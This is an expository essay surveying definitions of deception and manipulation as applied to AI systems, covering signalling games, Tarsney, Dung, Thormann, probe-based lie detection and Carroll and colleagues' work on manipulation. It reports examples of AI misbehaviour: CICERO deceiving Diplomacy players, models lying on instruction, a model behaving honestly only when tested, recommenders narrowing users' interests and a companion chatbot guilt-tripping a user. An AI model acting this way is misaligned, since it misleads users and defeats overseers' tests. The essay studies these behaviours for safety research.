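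Whether a statement is deceptive under this definition also depends on the question chosen. A teacher who tells children that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets moves them away from the right answer about where electrons are, but towards the right answer about what atoms contain. Nearly every useful simplification counts as deceptive about something. The definition avoids contradiction by applying to one question at a time, but it doesn't specify the questions on which a system must not mislead.

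AI judges also apply the same rules differently. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) used a definition of deception that did not require intent and covered claims that conflict with the evidence or go beyond it. Three models judged the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 found no deception in 82% of them, Opus-4.7 in 80% and Grok-4.3 in 95%. Despite their similar totals, GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 disagreed about 26 conversations. When the three judges compared three systems, GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 each ranked itself first.

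Technically true statements may be especially hard to judge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, both human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Unlike a rubric that describes deceptive wording, Tarsney's definition at least gives researchers an independent way to check an annotating system, by testing whether the system's notes bring readers closer to what informed people think.

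### What if informed people still disagree?

The definition compares each person's beliefs with what she would believe if fully informed, so it doesn't require informed people to agree. Suppose two voters each think there is a 50% chance that a policy will work. With full information, the first would say 30% and the second 70%. An advertisement that moves both to 60% deceives the first voter but not the second.

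This makes sense for a private conversation but is awkward for a public statement with a single note attached. It also misses some personalised messages. A campaign's AI system could send a one-sided attack on the policy only to voters who would oppose it after full study. The attack would move them towards their informed beliefs and deceive nobody about whether the policy will work, even though they heard one side of the case and their opponents heard the other.

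A harder case is someone who reasons badly. Such a person might become more convinced of a conspiracy theory if she saw everything on the public internet, which contains a great deal of misinformation. An accurate correction that lowered her confidence in the theory would then count as deceptive. Tarsney accepts this kind of risk because he doesn't want developers deciding what people ought to believe. He trusts people who see both sides to respond reasonably, or at least not disastrously. If he is wrong about that on some questions, the definition will classify accurate corrections of people's errors as deceptive.

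### Selective persuasion and good outcomes

Much ordinary persuasion, like the car advertisement, counts as deceptive under this definition. One side of a fair debate can count as deceptive too. Suppose a juror with full information would think the defendant 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecution's speech moves her from 50% to 80%, and the defence's speech brings her back to 50%. If each speech is judged separately, the prosecution's is deceptive and the defence's is not. Reversing the order of the speeches could reverse that result.

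This would be a serious fault in a definition of fraud. It matters less when the usual response to a deceptive statement is a note giving the other side, which is roughly what the defence provides in court. But Tarsney also mentions that regulators could ban especially misleading models if someone could directly measure how misleading a model is. To do that, they would have to judge whole exchanges instead of single statements.

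The definition of manipulation is too narrow in another way, because it depends only on whether people would endorse what they end up doing. Suppose an assistant nags a man until he books a dental check-up, and on reflection he would endorse going. Under this definition the nagging is not manipulative, though it would be under accounts based on pressure. Similarly, exaggerating the benefits of exercise to someone who would endorse exercising anyway is deceptive but not manipulative.

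Tarsney defends judging manipulation by its outcomes. He points out that people also follow a very trustworthy adviser without deliberating. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines manipulation by its process, as influence that undermines a person's ability to deliberate. This definition fits the nagging case better. Tarsney's better handles open pressure that leads to a bad choice because, unlike some definitions written for AI, it does not require manipulation to be hidden.

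### Is counting honest mistakes a cost?

Tarsney's definition deliberately includes mistakes. When a language model invents a slanderous story about a real person, there may be no intent to deceive, but readers still form a false belief about the victim. The model's sincerity is irrelevant to deciding whether to add a correction.

The cause of a misleading statement does matter for deciding how to repair the model. Tarsney says that hallucination, the confident invention of facts, is a capability problem that should shrink as systems improve, whereas deception and manipulation are alignment problems that will tend to get worse. Yet under his definition, a hallucination that convinces people is a deceptive statement, so the definition doesn't separate the two problems as his argument requires.

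## Deception defined by goals, and the objection that it needs something like belief

One way to separate deception from hallucination is to ask whether a system benefits from the false belief it causes, which doesn't require deciding whether the system has intentions. Biologists use a similar test so they can say that animals deceive without claiming that insects have complicated intentions. Female *Photuris* fireflies, for example, copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond.

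### A small signalling game

In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave this idea a formal definition using sender–receiver games. The sender knows the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both players' payoffs depend on the action and the state. Skyrms says a signal carries misinformation if it makes the true state less probable or a false state more probable. Such a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

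Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, test the definition on a game about an invented species. A third of the females live on land, a third are amphibious and a third live in water. A female signals to a male, who then chooses where to mate. In this table, the female's payoff comes first:

| Type of female | On land | In the water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
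| Land-dwelling | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose land-dwelling and amphibious females share one signal, and aquatic females use another. A male who receives the shared signal thinks the female is equally likely to be land-dwelling or amphibious. He can expect 8 on the beach but only 5 on land or in the water, so he chooses the beach. If he had known she was amphibious, he would have chosen the water, where he gets 10 and she gets 2.

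Under Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female who sends this signal deceives the male. The signal raises the probability that she lives on land from 1/3 to 1/2, and she gets 8 more and he gets 2 less than if he had known the truth.

Fallis and Lewis deny that the male has been misled. They compare him to someone who knows that a ball is under one of three cups, turns one over and finds nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises to 1/2, even for the wrong cup, but the person has still learned something. Likewise, the amphibious female told the male less than she could have, but she still brought him closer to the truth.

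They think that a different set of strategies in the same game does involve deception. Land-dwelling females send signal 1 in 7/9 of cases and signal 2 in the rest, while amphibious females do the reverse. A male who receives signal 1 from an amphibious female now thinks there is only a 2/9 chance that she is amphibious, which is less than the 1/3 he started with. Skyrms measures the information that a signal $m$ carries about a state $q$ as

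$$I(m,q)=\log_2\frac{P(q\mid m)}{P(q)}$$

This value is about $+0.58$ for the true state with the shared signal and $-0.58$ here. The male still chooses the beach, so the female again gets 10.

But she gains nothing extra from the misleading signal. She would also get 10 from signal 2, which makes the male *more* confident that she is amphibious. Fallis and Lewis reply that the signal is not accidental, because neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. That explains how the habit could persist, but not why females would have it in the first place.

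In a more convincing example from another of their games, an amphibious female would get 10 if the male knew what she was, but she can send only the signal aquatic females use, which earns her 2, or the one land-dwelling females use, which earns her 5. She therefore does better by sometimes passing as a land-dweller. Skyrms's definition does not count this as deception because it compares her 5 with the 10 she would have got if the male had known the truth. As with harm, whether she gains depends on the baseline used for comparison.

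On Fallis and Lewis's own view, a firefly's flash does not mislead the males once they have adapted, even when a male is about to be eaten. By then, a flash mainly indicates that some female is nearby, and it raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is not misleading, though they agree that it seems deceptive. This is a serious drawback of their view, since the firefly is one of the standard examples of animal deception.

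In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez raises a different objection to Skyrms's definition. He argues that it counts as deceptive some perfectly cooperative communication in which the sender and receiver have partly different interests but neither exploits the other.

### Does the deceiver have to gain?

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that a deceiver need not gain anything, since people sometimes tell lies that help someone else and harm the liar. They also imagine an animal that notices a new kind of predator and gives the alarm call for a familiar one. The call misinforms the others, but they flee in a way that is better than staying, though not ideal, while the caller endangers itself by drawing the predator's attention.

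However, Artiga and Paternotte still require a definition to meet the error condition. They meet it by appealing to function rather than the sender's gain, which definitions of animal deception had used to exclude honest mistakes. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to keep someone from getting information, and it succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists, whether through natural selection or somebody's intention.

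A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misinforms the others but does not deceive them. Monkeys have alarm calls because the calls have often enough been accurate. The account also covers human lies, and camouflage, which involves no signal. In *Deception as Mimicry* (2024), Artiga and Paternotte argue that signalling games have encouraged the wrong kind of definition, partly by focusing attention on deceptive signals.

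For a language model, training could play the role of natural selection. The model's tendency to give a false answer might have the function of misinforming people if human raters rewarded the answer because it fooled them, but not if the model simply picked up the falsehood from its training text. Both tendencies could produce the same sentence, so applying the account requires knowing the model's training history, which people outside the company that trained it rarely do.

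### Two surveys of AI deception

*AI Deception* (Park and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. The paper doesn't cite Skyrms, but its definition resembles his. "Systematically" excludes accidents, and the outcome corresponds to the sender's gain in his definition, although nobody has to lose by it.

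Their main example is CICERO, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported to Germany that they were ready to attack. England's false belief helped CICERO to win, and one can say so without deciding whether CICERO believed anything.

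Park and colleagues apply the definition too broadly when they include imitation. Early language models repeated the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis because developers had trained them to imitate text that contained it. The errors were systematic, and the training aimed at something other than truth, but the users' false beliefs were not a means to anything, since a model can imitate text equally well whether or not anyone believes the result.

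A second survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* from November 2025, draws openly on the study of animal signals. It defines a signal as deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, under some model of limited rationality.
3. The receiver's belief conflicts with the signaller's belief, though it need not be false.

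The survey presents this definition as working whether or not the system has anything like mental states, yet the third condition mentions the signaller's belief. The definition also allows people to be deceived into believing the truth. Suppose a navigation assistant has outdated information that a bridge is closed, but tells a driver that it is open because drivers give short routes better ratings. If the bridge has reopened, the driver believes something true. All three conditions still seem to hold, but on the traditional definition the assistant has at most tried to deceive him.

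Requiring the receiver's belief to be false would remove both problems, but honest mistakes would then count as deception whenever they happened to benefit whoever made them. The survey has a separate test intended to distinguish deception from hallucination. A false output counts as a strategy if it becomes more likely when it is more useful to the system, if it recurs reliably in similar situations, and if it changes what people believe and do. A model that invents a citation because it can't look up the real one has made an error, even if the user is impressed. If the model invents citations more often when doing so wins people's trust, this is deception by the survey's test.

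Researchers can test for all three signs by varying the incentives and watching what the model does. In a related study, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) used tools from signalling theory to examine whether models deceive without instruction when deception would be rational, and whether better reasoners do so more.

### Dung's two-step account

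Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, starts with the minimal condition that a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. More exactly, the behaviour must occur *because* the false beliefs serve those goals. As Thormann explains, Dung uses "goal" in a modest sense, in which a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps explain and predict what it does.

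The word "because" excludes errors that happen to be profitable. It also seems to give sensible results in the signalling games. An amphibious female stands to gain from the male's mistake if passing as a land-dweller gets her 5 instead of 2, but not if either signal would get her 10.

Dung's second step is to compare the systems that meet the minimal condition. He describes each by its position on five dimensions:

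- skilfulness, or how likely its deception is to succeed;
- learning;
- deceptive inclination;
- explicitness, which concerns whether it has explicit internal representations;
- situational awareness, or how much information it has about its own circumstances.

Pluribus, a program that bluffed professional poker players, was very skilful, but only at poker, and it had no information about whether anyone was testing it for safety. A chatbot might be a much clumsier deceiver and still recognise a safety test. A single score for deceptiveness would hide this difference, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a test's results. Dung argues that researchers can study all five dimensions empirically, and hopes eventually to extend the account to animals.

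The low threshold is useful for this purpose because even weak or reflex-like deceivers meet it, but it is a problem if ordinary mistakes meet it too.

### The wrong date and the seahorse emoji

In a 2026 draft, Tom-Felix Thormann, who used to publish as Tom-Felix Berger, argues that a good definition of deception should exclude most typical cases of error, and that neither Dung's condition nor Tarsney's definition of deceptive statements does so.

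In his first example, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows the wrong date and she thinks it is Tuesday. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday.

Mary has made an honest mistake, but her statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition because it moved John away from what he would believe in semi-ideal conditions, where he would have all the relevant information. Dung's condition also seems to hold, because she showed John the phone to convince him, and convincing him stopped the mockery.

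Most liars gain nothing from the falsity of the beliefs they cause. A jeweller who sells glass as diamond profits because the customer thinks it is diamond, and would profit from that belief if it were true. If the falsity itself had to be useful, the condition would exclude ordinary fraud. So it would not help Dung to reply that the falsity of John's belief did nothing for Mary, who would have been just as happy to convince him if it really had been Tuesday.

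In the second example, a language model is trained on several forum discussions that claim a seahorse emoji exists. Unicode, the standard that lists the characters computers can display, has no such emoji, but the model represents the claim as true, in the same way that it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks about the emoji, the model answers that it exists and links to one of the discussions, which convinces her.

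This is again deceptive by Tarsney's definition. It also meets Dung's condition if the model has the goal of pleasing users and serves that goal by backing up its answers with sources. Thormann thinks the model has not deceived the user strategically, because its answer agrees with its own information.

Thormann grants that neither account fails on its own terms. Dung describes a minimal capacity for deception and Tarsney defines deceptive statements, but neither defines strategic deception. Dung also agrees that when a system has beliefs, whether it deceives depends more on those beliefs than on whether the false belief it causes serves its goals. Thormann claims that strategic deception needs a separate definition, and that slightly extending either account would not provide one.

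A separate definition is also meant to exclude reflexes. An opossum that plays dead causes a false belief that helps it survive, so it meets Dung's condition even if it responds to every predator the same way. A chatbot's flattery may be similar if the chatbot agrees with users only because training penalised disagreement. Thormann argues that researchers who write about strategic deception usually mean something more deliberate than this.

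### Do language models have beliefs?

The obvious remedy is to require that the deceiver disbelieve what it gets others to believe, but philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, and Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, attribute beliefs to language models on grounds like Dennett's, namely that it is easier to predict a chatbot by supposing that it knows where Paris is than by studying the billions of numbers inside it. Critics answer that the models behave too erratically for such explanations to work well. For belief, representationalists also require an internal representation that has the right function, such as tracking the truth.

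Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a language model plays characters, so any beliefs belong to the character. Park and colleagues reply that this makes little practical difference, because a model can learn to adopt deceptive roles and cause harm through them.

That is a good answer to the question of whether to worry, but it doesn't help with the error condition. Suppose a model plays a confident doctor who sincerely recommends a useless drug, while the model's internal states represent the drug as useless. Whether this is error or deception depends on whether the relevant belief is the character's or the model's. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) points out that the role-playing view has many versions, that researchers apply them inconsistently, and that it is unclear what each predicts.

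### Beliefs and desires that a thermostat could have

Thormann tries to avoid the dispute by defining weaker states, which he calls g-beliefs and g-desires ("g" for "generalised"). They are whatever states play two roles together:

1. A g-belief that $p$ and a g-desire for $q$ function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about $q$ if $p$ is true.
2. The two can vary separately. The same g-belief with a different g-desire, or the same g-desire with a different g-belief, can lead to different behaviour.

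"Function" has the same sense here as in Artiga and Paternotte's account. The states exist because they play these roles, whether by a designer's intention or because they were useful in training. A g-belief can therefore be false, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

A thermostat meets both conditions because one of its states tracks the room's temperature, another sets a target, and changing either one can change whether the heating comes on. A table's legs have the function of keeping it steady, but the table doesn't meet the conditions because it can't respond differently to different circumstances. An animal's alarm call also fails if it is a fixed response that both registers a predator and triggers flight, since the information can't be separated from the instruction to flee.

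Thormann argues that if a thermostat can have these states, attributing them to a language model should be much less controversial than attributing beliefs to it. These states require no mind or consciousness.

### Thormann's definition of strategic deception

With these states in place of belief and intention, Thormann reconstructs the traditional definition. An entity $E$ strategically deceives an agent $A$ if and only if:

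1. $E$'s behaviour causes $A$ to g-believe a false proposition $p$, or prevents $A$ from coming to g-believe that $p$ is false.
2. $E$ g-believes that $p$ is false.
3. The behaviour results from two states of $E$, in the way that such states function to cause behaviour:
   - a g-desire that $A$ g-believe $p$, or that $A$ not g-believe that $p$ is false;
   - a g-belief that this behaviour will make $A$ g-believe $p$.

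The first clause requires success, as the traditional definition does. When only the other two hold, Thormann calls the act attempted deception, a category that is useful for safety tests that a model tries and fails to cheat. The second clause excludes Mary and the seahorse model, because both accept what they say. The third excludes the opossum, because its reflex doesn't depend on a g-belief about what the predator will think. It also excludes thermostats, which can't represent anyone's beliefs.

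A system can count as deceptive even if it can't deceive in all the ways humans can. Thormann imagines an AI that is trained on a game and develops internal states that track whether a certain move will give its opponent a false belief. If the AI makes the move exactly when that belief would help it win, it deceives strategically, though only about that game.

The second clause also helps with the car dealer who is honestly mistaken. Ward and colleagues' definition counts him as a deceiver, but Thormann's doesn't, provided that the dealer's belief in the car is a real state of his mind that would guide him in other situations, such as deciding whether to drive it himself.

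But the same clause excludes people who don't care about the truth. Michael, who has no idea whether the bridge is safe, does not think it is unsafe, so he has not strategically deceived Gertrude. The clause also excludes a model that is expert at winning a user's trust but has no information about whether its claim is true. Such a model could skilfully adapt a false story to each listener, which is the ability Thormann thinks makes strategic deception dangerous.

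Thormann argues that a system is more dangerous if it represents what its listeners believe and how they will respond, because it can then tailor its behaviour to them. Without such representations, it is limited to reflexes and unsystematic falsehoods, which are less likely to succeed. He agrees with Tarsney that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever happens inside it, but claims that his own category identifies dangerous systems with fewer false alarms.

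That may be right for a system trying to escape its operators' control, which has to deceive the particular people watching it, but it is less clear for mass persuasion. A single message can mislead a million people without any flexibility if it works on 1% of 100 million readers. A regulator who looked only for strategic deception would miss this case, which Tarsney's definition covers.

### Looking for these states inside a model

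Thormann also wants the definition to guide researchers who study the internal mechanisms of models. A skilled deceiver may behave just like an honest system, so behaviour alone may not reveal the deception. Most "lie detectors" for language models look for outputs that the model internally represents as false, so they miss deception by true statements. On Thormann's definition, researchers should instead look for outputs that the model represents as giving someone a false belief.

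G-beliefs have to meet fewer requirements than beliefs. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 that a model's internal representations count as beliefs to the extent that they are accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used to produce answers. G-beliefs also have to be used, but they can be less accurate and coherent, and needn't be uniform. For example, a chatbot trained to please might systematically g-believe that its user's ideas are brilliant.

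The comparison with intentions is similar. In a 2025 paper on intention-like representations in language models, Iwan Williams proposed criteria that include directing behaviour, commitment, planning, abstraction and what he calls distality. Thormann says a g-desire with no stronger g-desire against it needs to meet only the first two.

So a model can have g-beliefs and g-desires more easily, but they aren't necessarily easier to find. The usual method is to train a probe, a simple program that learns to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes work best when the model represents truth in a similar way across many subjects, which g-beliefs don't require. The requirement about function also means that a researcher has to show that a state exists because it was useful in training, and they can't show this from a record of the model's current activity.

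The evidence that Thormann reviews is suggestive but incomplete. Several studies found patterns inside models that distinguish true statements from false ones, but these patterns might track something merely associated with truth, such as social acceptability. Other studies altered a model's stored facts so that it said Seattle's Space Needle was in Paris. This shows that some representations of facts affect a model's answers, but the researchers found those representations by a different method from the one used in the studies of true and false statements.

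The best evidence about desire-like states comes from a 2024 study by Wannan Yang and colleagues. They told models to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. All four combinations produced distinguishable activity. In models capable of lying, an instruction to lie made the patterns for true and false statements swap places in the final layers. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity from the honest condition, the models answered honestly.

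This suggests that the models had separate states for what was true and for whether to say it, as the second condition on g-beliefs requires. But the instruction came from the experimenters, and a model can follow an instruction to say false things without representing what anyone will believe as a result. In another study, Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that models represent the beliefs of characters in stories. Thormann concludes that nobody has yet shown that such representations help cause a model's deceptive answers.

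He proposes an experiment to test whether representing someone as acquiring a false belief helps cause a model's deception. Researchers would train a probe to recognise this representation and check whether it is active as the model finishes a deceptive answer. They would then disrupt the representation. If the model became worse at deceiving but could still answer honest questions equally well, which would rule out general damage, the representation would have helped to cause the deception.

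### What if there is nothing there to find?

The experiment assumes that a g-belief about someone else's mind corresponds to a pattern that a probe can detect. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* (2025) questions this assumption. Describing a system's beliefs and intentions differs from describing the algorithm it runs, and the parts of one description may not correspond to the parts of the other.

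Psychological descriptions of a model sometimes match simple internal mechanisms. For example, researchers have found a single direction in some models' internal activity that reliably triggers a refusal to answer, which corresponds to "the model has decided to refuse". But an intention to deceive might consist of many simpler states, or a model might store the same fact in several overlapping ways.

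In the hardest case, no part of the system corresponds to the state. When a chess program searches through possible moves, the knowledge that one move is better than another can come from running the whole search, with no single component containing it. Looking for an intention in one circuit might then be like the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's visitor, who had seen every part of a campus and still asked where the university was.

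Even if this argument is right, studying mechanisms may still be useful. The recommended approach is to break strategic deception into abilities that researchers can study separately, such as modelling the world, modelling oneself, modelling the user, pursuing long-term goals and concealing one's reasoning. Some of these may have simple counterparts even if deception as a whole does not.

If they don't, Thormann says one could instead attribute g-beliefs and g-desires to a system whenever doing so best explains its behaviour or internal computations, without finding a separate state for each. The chess program would then count as g-believing that a move is good. But if the evidence came only from behaviour, the definition would be much closer to the behavioural ones he criticises. Thormann replies that it would still pick out a more complex kind of behaviour, because the attribution is justified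 only where no purely behavioural explanation does as well. Researchers would therefore have to rule out reflexes and imitation by testing how a model adapts to different listeners. This method could fail if a model were skilled enough to behave honestly whenever someone tested it.

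## Manipulation defined by incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Unlike deception, manipulation does not require a false belief. Someone can manipulate a friend into not flying by telling her about real, recent plane crashes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and treat deception as one kind of manipulation among several.

Carroll and colleagues are mainly interested in manipulation that no designer planned. A language model can learn it by imitating manipulative people's writing, and a system that learns from clicks or approval may learn to manipulate because doing so gets more of them. Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but don't settle on one definition. They suggest ways to measure each feature and have doubts about all of them.

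### Incentives

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. Carroll and colleagues suggest finding incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which marks decisions and rewards as a structural causal game does. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its reward.

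Their example is a recommender system that chooses posts for a user. Let $s_0$ be her interests today, $a_0$ the post she sees and $r_0$ the system's reward, and let $s_1$, $a_1$ and $r_1$ be the same things tomorrow. The arrows are

$$(s_0,a_0)\to r_0,\qquad (s_0,a_0)\to s_1,\qquad (s_1,a_1)\to r_1$$

Today's post affects her interests tomorrow, which affect tomorrow's reward. If the system maximises the sum of its rewards, the path $a_0\to s_1\to r_1$ gives it an incentive to change her interests.

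Suppose her interests are so varied that the system can get a click only half the time. If it shows her celebrity gossip, she is less likely to click today, but her interests narrow and she becomes easier to predict.

| Today's post | Chance of a click today | Chance of a click tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits her current interests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

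A system that optimizes only for today's clicks shows her the first post, while one that optimizes over both days shows her the gossip. Carroll and colleagues note that many platforms seem to be considering long-term objectives, which engineers had hoped would reduce clickbait. Such objectives could instead encourage slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

Designers can hide the incentive, as with the signaller in the war game. Here they train the system as if posts never changed anyone's interests. Gossip is then worth only $0.4+0.5=0.9$ clicks, so the system doesn't choose it.

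An incentive is not enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Deciding what to include in the diagram can also be hard, because people's beliefs and preferences don't separate neatly into variables.

The diagram can also miss manipulation learned by imitation. A model that learns to predict internet text reduces its errors by reproducing manipulative passages, but its training includes no reader for it to influence. The diagram therefore has no path through anyone's mind, even though the model may manipulate people once they use it. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues recommend examining the whole training setup as well as the objective.

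Philosophers generally don't require the manipulator to gain anything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving manipulates Tonya for her own good, to stop her from going back to an abusive partner. Incentives are more useful for preventing manipulation than for defining it, because designers can change them.

### Intent

Carroll and colleagues use intent to distinguish systems that influence people systematically from those that do so by accident. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what the system does.

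Two ways to measure intent are Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which Ward and colleagues also used for deception, and one from Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper. On Ashton's most basic definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Both definitions are hard to apply to a language model because nobody can directly observe its goals or how it represents the world.

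A third approach, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is to change how the world responds to the system and see whether the system adapts. Suppose the recommender now serves people whose interests never narrow. If it had been showing gossip in order to narrow users' interests, it should go back to posts that get more clicks today. But if engineers retrain the recommender on the new users, its behaviour would also change, even if it doesn't plan when it picks a post. The test could then reveal more about the training process than about the finished system.

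Carroll and colleagues see difficulties both in including intent in the definition and in leaving it out. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. But if intent is left out, a system that tries actions at random during training would count as manipulative if it happened on one that was covert, harmful and rewarded.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) require intent in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, where they hold that a manipulator intentionally exploits people's vulnerabilities. Noggle does too, because he treats manipulation as an *attempt* to get someone to make a mistake.

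According to Klenk's account in *(Online) Manipulation*, a person can manipulate someone without intending to mislead them, as long as the person has an aim and is indifferent to showing them any reasons. In a later post, Klenk gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to.

A recommender that maximises clicks is indifferent in this way, because its reward doesn't depend on whether users see a good reason to click. Whether it manipulates anyone then depends on whether it can have aims, and Carroll and colleagues' behavioural notion of intent could help decide that. But the combined definition would be very broad, because a chatbot that offers sound evidence only because evidence works best would also count as manipulative. Klenk can accept this more easily than most, because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition.

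Kate Manne's example of Joan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, also suggests that manipulation doesn't require a conscious plan. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend this. One could ask of Joan, as of the recommender, whether she would keep giving the presents if nobody felt guilty.

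### Covertness

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them. But they may misunderstand how the system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring people's understanding of the system instead, for example by testing how well they can predict what it will do.

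The paper leaves open what a person must be unaware of for influence to be covert. She might not know how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that there is a system at all. The paper still concludes that manipulation probably has to be covert. It calls influence that a person knows about persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't.

This doesn't account for a person who knowingly gives in to nagging. Carroll and colleagues define coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, but a parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's complaints could have refused, and she hasn't meaningfully accepted the influence either.

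Susser and colleagues also think manipulation must be hidden. They suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence, and say that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target doesn't realise what the manipulator is doing.

Klenk replies with cases in which the influence works even though the target understands it. In one, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly why, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. In another case, which Klenk takes from Moti Gorin, a worker drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic who is competing with him for a promotion. He makes no secret of wanting her to relapse, and she does.

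Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a victim who discovers the influence by luck has not been manipulated. Whether someone manipulates should depend on what they do, not on how observant their target is. Klenk worries that the hidden-influence view would lead governments to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators.

His examples are persuasive, but covertness may still be worth measuring. People can't easily resist an influence they don't notice, so reducing covertness may prevent some manipulation even if it isn't part of the definition.

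### Harm

Carroll and colleagues draw on Richens and colleagues' way of measuring harm, which compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened. That comparison is hard to choose when the outcome is a change in someone's preferences. If we compare a user with how she was at the start, every significant change counts as harm, even if she has only become better informed by reading the news.

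An alternative is to estimate her "natural shifts", the changes she would have gone through without the recommender. But "without the recommender" could mean that she sees random posts, the newest posts, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all. She might also have become more polarised on her own, and it is not obvious that a system should preserve that change. Designers face the same difficulties in choosing a default action.

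Carroll and colleagues also consider asking users what they want. Facebook could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and its recommender could take the answers into account. Researchers could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking would be much easier than finding out what people would endorse in Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, but platforms would have a financial reason to ignore some of the answers.

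Other researchers have tried to avoid judgments about harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program would then manipulate students just by putting maths exercises in the best order for learning.

Most philosophers don't think manipulation has to leave its target worse off. Susser and colleagues say that a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, though the benefit may justify it. They do think manipulation harms a person's autonomy, but this is a different harm from the kind found by comparing outcomes.

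### A companion chatbot that makes its user feel guilty

Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed. It replies that it will be lonely and that she is all it has. She knows that the company earns more when she stays longer, and that the chatbot learned to say such things for that reason. She feels guilty anyway and stays for another hour, although she thinks she should sleep.

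The chatbot has an incentive, because a path leads from its message, through her guilt, to its reward. If it stops making such appeals to people who don't respond to guilt, that is evidence of intent. She loses some sleep, which is a small harm. But the influence isn't covert.

The table compares this case with two others, assuming that the chatbot can have aims and that one of them is to keep her talking. The last column shows whether each case counts as manipulation under a definition that requires all four of Carroll and colleagues' features.

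| What keeps her talking | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open appeal to guilt | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| A true reminder that a quiz she wants to finish closes at midnight, chosen only because it works | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| A softer voice late at night, which she doesn't notice | Manipulation | Manipulation if it leads her into a mistake | Manipulation | Manipulation if it harms her |

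Under Noggle's 2025 account, the appeal to guilt is manipulative because she stays against her better judgment. The reminder about the quiz is not manipulative under this account, because it gives her a good reason to stay and so involves no mistake. Klenk's account still counts the reminder as manipulative, because the chatbot would have used it even if the reminder had revealed no reason to stay.

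Susser and colleagues could reply that she understands the company's motive in general but doesn't notice how guilt is affecting her at that moment. That may be true of some users. But if that were enough to make an influence hidden, most emotional appeals would be hidden, and the condition would exclude very little.

If manipulation must be covert, a company could stop its chatbot from counting as manipulative by explaining the chatbot's tactics to users, even if those tactics still worked.

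### What philosophers have said about manipulation by machines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, which Noggle revised in March 2026, does not cite Carroll and colleagues, but it discusses their main problem, using the example of an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase sales or votes for a candidate. Such an algorithm could end up using tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

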